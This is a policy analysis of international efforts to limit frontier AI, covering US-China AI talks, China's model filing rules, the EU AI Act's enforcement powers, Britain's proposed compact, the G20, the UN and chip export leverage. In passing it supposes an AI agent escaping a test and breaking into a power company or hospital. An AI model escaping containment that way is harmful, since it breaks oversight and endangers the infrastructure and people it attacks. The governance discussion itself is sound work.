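Before President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments had last held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed after Trump's visit, during which he and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

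US and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on September 20. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Trade officials can bargain over chips and tariffs as well as safety, but they do not test models.

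Xi's state visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25, produced the main agreement. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two agreements but used "AI" throughout, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. A binding agreement, unlike a press release, would need a shared definition of what it covered.

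The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the White House released its fact sheet, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

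Experts at a Brookings Institution event in October had modest hopes for cooperation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanging methods for testing for loss of control and for containing models during tests, which would not require binding limits. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the governments could begin by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework yet, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said "the short answer is no," citing different views of the risk and a lack of data.

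On November 10, Bessent said he expected the November exchange to cover best practices for testing models before release and keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

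The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control," but it does not mention military decisions.

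| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchanges on the risks and benefits of "SI" | The same, for "AI" | Members and detailed agenda |
| Incident channel | Warnings about serious incidents | The same channel, with few details | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel and what follows a warning |
| Testing before release | An expected exchange of best practices | Not listed in the public summary | Which tests, and what each side would share |
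| Military decisions | Human involvement, according to Bessent | Xi's general call for human control of AI | Which decisions, what involvement means and who checks |

Bessent described the military rule in two ways, saying first that humans must be involved in "any military decisions" and also that AI must not act alone in "major military actions." An air-defense system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the stricter version but perhaps not the looser one. Being involved could mean choosing a target or merely approving the software's choice. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

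Neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's report describes any result on testing, so the military pledge is the only new outcome on AI that either account attributes to the Shenzhen meeting. The pledge has no published text and no penalty for breaking it. Even if both countries kept it, it would not limit what their companies could train.

The incident channel could become useful sooner, but only if companies report incidents quickly to their own governments. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing would want to know within hours that this was an accident, but OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia about the Medicare breach. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) cites a warning that, without shared alert criteria, one country could misread a technical failure as an attack. The leaders expect to meet again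 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Beijing could impose at home

China already has something close to pre-release approval. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of shaping public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Legally, this is a filing, but companies generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

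Under the technical standard for these filings, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business violations and personal rights, so the test measures little about whether the model can hack into systems or escape control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so like the American bills that cover only release, they don't limit training or internal use.

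Beijing could extend these rules to training much more easily than Washington could. The Communist Party has committees inside most large private companies, and state investors have influence over decisions at subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba through small stakes. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was to begin. The next year, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. In Tsebelis's terms, the party leadership absorbs the other veto players, so a training cap would face no filibuster and almost no risk in court.

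Because so few actors in China can block a policy change, the government could also easily reverse a limit on AI. In late 2022, for example, it dropped most of its strict COVID-19 controls within about a month. A foreign government therefore could not rely much on a Chinese statute and would want continuing evidence that companies were obeying it.

A comprehensive AI law could still make a limit clearer. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. In 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would require permits for AI on a "negative list," which could include large training runs. Legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law. The amended law, in effect since January 2026, provides for supporting AI research and monitoring risks more closely, but it does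 not cap development.

China's newest proposal, published by the commerce ministry on October 16, 2026, would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A company could comply and still train a model of any size in China, although the government would learn more from the registrations about which companies had which technologies.

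### Why Beijing might refuse

China's strongest reason to resist binding limits on AI is economic growth. Its property market is weak and its workforce is shrinking, so officials hope that AI will raise productivity. The AI Plus plan sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A cap on frontier training would leave existing models in use, but the government would still have to slow an industry it has told every ministry to promote.

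Local governments have their own reasons to resist. Officials compete to attract AI companies, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces had cut power bills by up to half for data centers using Chinese chips. A province will be reluctant to report violations at a data center it has subsidized.

After Beijing banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, researchers at the University of Cambridge found that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that summer. By September it was back above 20%, apparently because miners were operating in secret. A large training cluster is harder to hide than scattered mining machines, but Beijing would still need its own inspectors in the provinces to enforce limits on AI.

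Open models also win China users and influence abroad, because a foreign company that distrusts a service run from China can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A limit on releasing powerful open models would weaken that strategy, but an agreement that allowed their release would leave the United States facing models that no government could recall.

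Chinese distrust of American motives may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Asia Times describes Chinese commentators who think Washington sought the talks because it feared losing the race, and expect further chip controls to make China more self-sufficient. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten those controls again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Chinese negotiators could reasonably suspect that a cap on computing would be another way to keep China behind, and that inspectors would be spies.

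A mutual limit on AI development would appeal to Beijing. If it slowed the United States, which leads, at least as much as it slowed China, China would lose no ground. The Chinese Communist Party, which already censors chatbots, also has an obvious interest in preventing AI systems that nobody can control.

### Would restraint hand China the lead?

Opponents of American limits argue that China would use any slowdown to catch up. Its models are already close to American ones, and nobody could be sure of finding a secret project. A Chinese lead could give an authoritarian government better cyberweapons and make the rest of the world depend on its AI. A White House memo has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A government that tolerates such theft might also cheat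 on a treaty.

Suppose China is six months behind the United States in AI development, and the United States halves its speed. If China keeps its old speed, it gains half a month of progress every month and catches up in a year. If it overtook the United States, American officials would have to choose between accepting second place and quickly abandoning the limit.

Catching up would take China longer if its progress depends on American progress. Some Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). If an American slowdown also slowed China's progress by a quarter, catching up would take two years instead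 of one. Opponents can't easily claim both that China got this far by copying American models and that it would keep the same pace without new ones to copy.

Supporters of limits also point out that the United States has much more computing power than China and can keep its export controls while it slows down. This is plausible for a year or two. Over a longer period, the controls push China to build its own chips, and they make it harder to reach the mutual agreement supporters want.

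Another reply is that fear of a rival can create a race that would not otherwise happen. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers, and the actual number was only a handful. The United States had been ahead, but belief in a "missile gap" had already helped to justify a large American buildup. Today's evidence about China is more mixed. Its companies are close behind American ones, but its government puts more emphasis on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first.

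None of these replies fully answers the objection to a long American cap with no Chinese counterpart. China's own approval process shows that a country can require a short review before release and still catch up. If the cap were mutual, the objection would depend on verification, and American officials would have to decide whether inspectors could find a violation in time for the United States to respond.

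### What each side would need from the other

| Issue | What Washington would need from Beijing | What Beijing would need from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A count of all its AI chips, including Chinese-made ones and those it rents abroad | Access to more chips, or at least no tighter controls while it complies |
| Inspection | Access to large data centers, including those with military links | The same access in America, with protection against spying |
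| Relative position | No rapid catch-up under cover of the limit | No permanent second place |
| Durability | Continuing evidence that companies and provinces obey | An act of Congress or a treaty that the next president would find hard to abandon |
| Open models | Limits on publishing the most capable weights | The same limits on American companies, and help for countries that lose access |

The United States could license better chips to Chinese data centers that accept monitoring. China would get more computing power, and the United States would see how China used some of it. But the deal would not cover Chinese-made chips, and China has shown little interest in the H200s it can already buy. American officials would also have to accept strengthening a rival, so the deal makes sense only if it also lets them monitor China's other chips.

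The relative position of the United States and China is the hardest issue in the table. Negotiators could avoid choosing between an equal speed limit and an equal ceiling by setting a ceiling above today's best models, letting China reach it, and requiring both governments to agree before either country went higher. The United States would then give up part of its lead in return for an assurance that China would stop at the same point. An American president who believes that the winner of the AI race takes everything is unlikely to accept that.

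Smaller exchanges could help each side judge the other, provided that a government that meant to race would be less willing to take part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington sees an even chance that Beijing would hold back. A Chinese government that meant to hold back would report an embarrassing AI incident 90% of the time, and one that meant to race would do so 40% of the time. After one honest report, Washington should raise its estimate to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.20), or 69%, just above the two-thirds it needs in the stag hunt. But if a racing government would report the incident 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 53%. Either kind of government would sign a general statement about human control, so Washington would learn little from a signature. Opening a large data center to foreign inspectors would be much stronger evidence, because a government with a secret training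 program would have far more to lose by agreeing to it.

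## The European Union, Britain, the United Nations and groups of smaller states

Outside the United States and China, the European Union has the strongest legal power over frontier models, because it can make a company take a model off a market of about 450 million people. Britain has expert testers but wants international principles before it passes a law. The UN Security Council could bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make things that every frontier developer needs. They could slow the whole industry, but only by defying the United States, which they all rely on for defense.

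### What the EU's AI Act requires

Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and reduce any risk of large-scale harm in the EU. Such risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the models and their hardware from hackers.

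A developer can follow a code of practice to show that it complies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code but Meta has not. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same duties and can expect more questions from the Commission.

Without an approval rule, a company can run its own tests, release the model and let officials read the results afterwards. But since August 2026 the Commission has had several ways to enforce the duties.

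| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and test results | It must explain the purpose of the request |
| Evaluation | Test a model or appoint experts to do so, with access to its source code | The information was insufficient, or the EU's scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk |
| Measures | Make a company comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
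| Fines | Take up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

By Christoph's estimate, the maximum fine for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion, thousands of times California's maximum.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the clause on recalls contains no such requirement. Ordering a recall without an evaluation could save weeks in an emergency. The company could still ask the EU's courts to overturn the decision, and judges would want to know why officials had skipped that step.

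The same article lets the Commission make a company's promises binding. If OpenAI offered to stop running hacking tests on computers connected to the internet, the Commission could accept the offer and close the case, then fine the company if it later broke its promise. This is probably the easiest way for any government today to turn a developer's voluntary commitment into a binding limit.

### How the Commission has used its powers

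In August, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said they mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Mätzler reports that the office also asked developers of the most capable models about their Article 55 duties.

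The Commission took a harder tone on September 11, when Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. According to Bot Mutiny, later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The Commission has not announced any fine or recall.

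Four months is too short to call that a failure. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X under that law in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. An AI model would be obsolete after that long, so for AI the threat of a quick restriction matters more than the threat of a fine.

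The law may also not cover the incidents that prompted the requests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, which seems to exempt an experimental model that escapes from a test. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission could argue that a company selling one version of a model must control the risks of building it, and the company could answer that the experimental version was a different model. Until a court decides, it is uncertain how far the law covers companies' internal use of their models.

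American pressure is another obstacle. Less than a month after the Commission fined X, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law. Recalling an American company's best model would be far more provocative, and the EU depends on the United States for much of its defense.

### What the amendments delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. National Law Review reports that the rules for AI in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys from August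 2028. Some companies got until December 2, 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The amendments did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. They also gave the AI Office more to supervise, including AI products that a company builds on its own model. The EU therefore loosened its rules for hospitals and employers that use AI but kept the rules most relevant to limiting frontier development.

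The original act took more than three years to get from proposal to law, but the omnibus took about eight months, so the EU could add pre-release approval within a year if its institutions agreed. The Commission would have to propose it. The European Parliament would then have to pass it, as would at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

No single government could veto the change, but Germany, France, Italy and any fourth country could block it together. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy tried to replace binding rules on general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. They failed, but they might win a future dispute over binding rules.

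### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can become global standards without a treaty. After the EU required a common charging port, for example, Apple put it on iPhones worldwide. California has a similar influence over the rest of the United States.

The effect depends on whether a company can easily split its product by region. In 2018, as the EU's data protection law took effect, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would not come under the law.

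AI safety testing is hard to split between markets. A company that has tested a model and written up the results for Brussels can use the same work in California or Seoul at little extra cost. But developers can easily release a model in some markets and not others. In 2024 Meta released models that handle images but did not offer them in the EU. If the EU required approval before release, developers could sell a new model in America while Europeans waited.

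A cap on training would spread even less, because a foreign company will accept an EU rule only if complying costs it less than the European market is worth. Suppose a developer makes $3 billion a year in profit from European customers. It would pay $100 million a year for tests that EU law requires. But if the EU demanded that it stop training larger models anywhere, and this cost it $10 billion, the developer would leave the European market or offer Europeans an older model.

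Other governments may also copy EU law, but the copies can be weak. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, includes safety duties for the largest models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The claim that EU rules spread is therefore fairly convincing for testing and disclosure, but it gives little reason to expect a European cap or approval rule to bind companies elsewhere.

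### Britain's Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI that he wants to name the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four elements.

| Element | What a binding version might require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Monitoring, and a tested way to shut a model down | Nobody knows how to guarantee the result |
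| Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly | A deadline and a penalty for silence | Defining an incident |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | A right of access to models and records | Protecting secrets |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | Unclear | It is an aspiration with no obvious test |

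None of the elements would cap development or make a company wait for approval. The second and third could become ordinary law fairly easily. The first is the most ambitious, because the AI Security Institute had warned a day earlier that no known method could ensure it.

Burnham wants to agree on the compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He announced the broader plan in September, before his first meeting as prime minister with President Trump. He told reporters that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China, and the institute's expertise, could make the country an "honest broker" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

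The government has put these principles ahead of a domestic AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham has some reason to put the principles first. A strict British law would cover a small market, and a developer that disliked it could release its products in Britain last. Ministers also want American investment, and in September 2025 American technology companies promised £31 billion for Britain.

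But Britain could act much faster than most democracies, and waiting would give up that advantage. Labour has a large majority in the House of Commons, and the unelected House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models before release, which would fill one of the gaps that the Commons business committee lists in *Guardrails for growth*. Burnham could keep negotiating in the meantime. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set binding national targets seven years before the Paris Agreement, and several countries later adopted similar laws.

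The British government is already taking this approach to computer security. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would extend the rules to data centers. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would have to report it within a day, but the developer whose agent escaped would have no matching duty under British law. Britain could add one without any other country's agreement.

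Britain also has some power over development itself, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could require a license for frontier research done in Britain. It could not do much if Google moved the researchers or ran the training on computers abroad, so this power is best suited to rules modest enough that Google would not find it worth moving to avoid them.

### What the G20 can and can't do

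The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, no court and no power to make law. Its members adopt statements by consensus, so any of them can object to a sentence, and the statements are not legally binding.

The United States used its 2026 G20 presidency to promote light regulation. Before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). On September 2 the ministers unanimously adopted American-drafted guidelines, which The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes as a win for the Trump administration.

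The ministers' statement calls on G20 members to write their own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies," while leaving room for international discussion. The accompanying guidelines, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), recommend that governments use existing laws where possible, add regulation only to fill gaps those laws can't, and consider what people lose when adoption is slow. Cooperation between countries is to be voluntary.

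Neither text says that governments should not create an AI regulator, though the preference for existing frameworks suggests this. Australia, a G20 member, announced a new AI safety regulator ten weeks later and faced no penalty. A Manchester Compact adopted in the same way would be no more binding on its members.

Burnham would also need agreement from governments that want different things. Trump opposes global regulation, while China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, backed the United Nations at the September meeting as the main channel for setting AI standards (Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026)). The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called consensus in the G20 "no small feat" even for a statement in favor of innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026)).

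Britain managed something similar in November 2023, when it persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. But the declaration created no duties, and the compact would probably have to be about as general for the United States and China to sign it. Britain could instead invite only willing countries to sign. At the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, the other members adopted a declaration even though the United States had stayed away and objected.

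A G20 agreement can lead to binding rules if members then write it into their own laws. In 2021 its leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies. The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea enacted it. To deal with holdouts, the plan let a country collect the missing tax from a company whose home government did not collect it. The US Congress never adopted the tax, and Republicans threatened to retaliate against countries that collected it from American companies. In January 2026 the countries behind the plan agreed to exempt those companies from its main provisions. An AI agreement that relied on other countries to discipline American developers could easily end the same way.

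### The United Nations

The Security Council is the only international body that could impose a limit on every country without each one ratifying a treaty, because UN members must carry out its binding decisions. A resolution needs nine of the 15 members' votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

The Council used this power broadly in 2004, when Resolution 1540 ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution on AI might require states to protect powerful models from theft, or to punish people who use them to make such weapons. The permanent members could accept that more easily than a cap, since it would mostly restrict others. None of them would vote for a limit on its own companies unless it had already decided to accept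 that limit.

On September 23, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting and secure channels for sharing safety incidents. Amodei said that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company." Both promised to slow down if they saw a threat. But even with the companies' support, a resolution cannot get past the American veto as long as Trump opposes global regulation.

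The UN's newer bodies on AI have no power to bind anyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes research on non-military AI. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it has no right to inspect companies' models. The Dialogue is a regular meeting where governments and others exchange views. Despite the panel's limited powers, the United States voted against its membership in February 2026. The Assembly approved the membership by 117 votes to 2.

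Scientific advice can still help governments agree on a danger, as the UN climate panel's did. But the panel published its first report in 1990, and the first treaty with binding limits on emissions, the Kyoto Protocol, came seven years later. At that pace, an AI treaty would arrive after 2030.

The General Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty by majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, so its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. A majority vote gets around the veto, but the treaty doesn't bind a country that refuses to join.

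### A binding convention with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty called the Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed it under President Biden. The treaty takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

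Parties to the convention must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government can apply the convention's rules or address the risks in some other way. Governments do not have to apply the convention to national security activities, and it does not cover national defense. It also exempts research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

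Those exemptions exclude most of what a limit on frontier development would cover. The convention mentions bans, but it only requires each party to "assess the need" for one on uses that the party considers incompatible with human rights. No court enforces the convention, and the parties review one another's reports. It is binding in that states that join accept legal duties, but it would hardly affect a company training the world's most capable model.

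### Control over the chip supply

The smaller states with the most leverage over AI have little say in how companies use it. They control its hardware.

| Country | What it supplies | What would happen if it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | New advanced factories could not open, and existing ones would suffer without parts and servicing |
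| Taiwan | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | Most new AI chips would disappear within months |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three main makers of the fast memory that AI chips need | Chip designers would face a severe shortage |
| Japan | Its companies make most of the world's photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used on every chip | Factories would slow down or stop once their stocks ran out |

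These governments already restrict some exports. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 both the Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules on less advanced equipment. They did this largely because the US government asked them to.

Using the same power against American companies would be much harder, because the countries that hold it depend on the United States. About three-quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North American customers, and Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. South Korea and Japan host American troops. ASML's EUV machines contain a light source developed in San Diego, so the United States could respond to a Dutch embargo by cutting off parts.

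China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order within two months. China is also trying to build its own EUV machines, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype.

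Even a complete embargo would only slow AI development, because companies would keep the chips they had. Suppose the stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, and training becomes six times as efficient each year. After two years without an embargo, developers could do the equivalent of 144 times as much training as today (4 × 36). With no new chips, they could still do 36 times as much. That is a large cut, but a frontier developer could continue to improve its models for years.

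The four countries' leverage would be much more useful for supporting a deal between the United States and China. Such a deal would need the four countries' help to track new chips and cut off violators, and helping to enforce it would be far less risky than imposing a limit on the two superpowers.

### What a coalition could enforce

A coalition of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would have an economy roughly as large as the United States'. Its members could agree to bar developers from selling a frontier model in any of their markets until a joint body has tested it. A developer would have to weigh the cost of complying against the profits from all six markets, so the coalition could demand more than the EU can alone. Developers would also need only one approval instead of six.

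The coalition could enforce that rule with fines and by blocking sales. It could also require licenses for large training runs in its own data centers. But by Epoch AI's rough figures, everyone outside the United States and China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so the licenses would not cover most frontier training. The coalition also could not prevent an American company from using a model internally, or stop people from downloading a Chinese one.

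Members would also be tempted to leave. If approval took 60 days, their businesses would complain that American rivals got each new model two months earlier. A government that left could get the model at once while still benefiting from the others' tests. The coalition would be more stable if the tests were short and members got something in return, such as early access for their cyber defenders.

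### The landmine treaty as a test

In the 1990s, countries that wanted to ban antipersonnel mines faced a similar problem. Talks on an existing weapons treaty required consensus, and the major military powers would not accept a ban. In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty. The negotiators could decide by a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus, and 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. China and Russia did not join either.

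The treaty still achieved a lot. More than 160 countries joined and together destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The ban also affected countries that never joined. The United States kept its mines but has hardly used any since 1991, and the legal trade in mines almost ended.

But casualties rose above 6,000 again in 2024, partly because of wars in Ukraine and Myanmar. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the mine ban treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They had accepted the ban when they felt safe, but came to think they might need mines against Russia, which had never joined.

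Frontier AI is harder to limit than landmines. Most armies could manage without antipersonnel mines, but many governments expect AI to be decisive in war and in the economy. Each country that stops laying mines also saves some lives, even if Russia carries on, whereas if the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, a treaty among 160 countries achieves little while one country outside it builds the system. A coalition modeled on the landmine campaign could not be relied on to prevent a catastrophe, but it could reduce ordinary misuse and perhaps make reckless development shameful, which might influence researchers and investors.

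### Ranking the actors

This ranking is based on the strictest limit each actor could plausibly enact without the United States or China. It gives more weight to what a government might do than to what it could do in theory, so Taiwan is not at the top even though it has the most physical leverage.

| Rank | Actor | Strictest plausible limit | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | European Union | Approval before a model goes on sale in the EU, after an amendment to the AI Act | Training and internal use elsewhere |
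| 2 | Britain | The same for a smaller market, plus licenses for frontier research in Britain | Research that companies move abroad |
| 3 | Other mid-sized states, such as Australia | Incident reporting and conditions on sales | Companies that decide to leave |
| 4 | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | Export limits on chips or equipment, most plausibly with American support | Chips already sold |
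| 5 | UN Security Council | Rules against terrorists and other private groups | Anything a permanent member wants to protect |
| 6 | G20 and UN General Assembly | None. They can only recommend limits or offer a treaty for states to join | Every country that declines |

Japan and South Korea could also set conditions on AI sales at home, as Australia plans to, so their low ranking applies only to their power over chips. The EU and Britain rank close together if the aim is to test models before public release. The EU's larger market makes its rule more costly to avoid, but Britain could probably pass one sooner, because its government needs only its own majority in the Commons and the Lords could delay the bill by a year at most.
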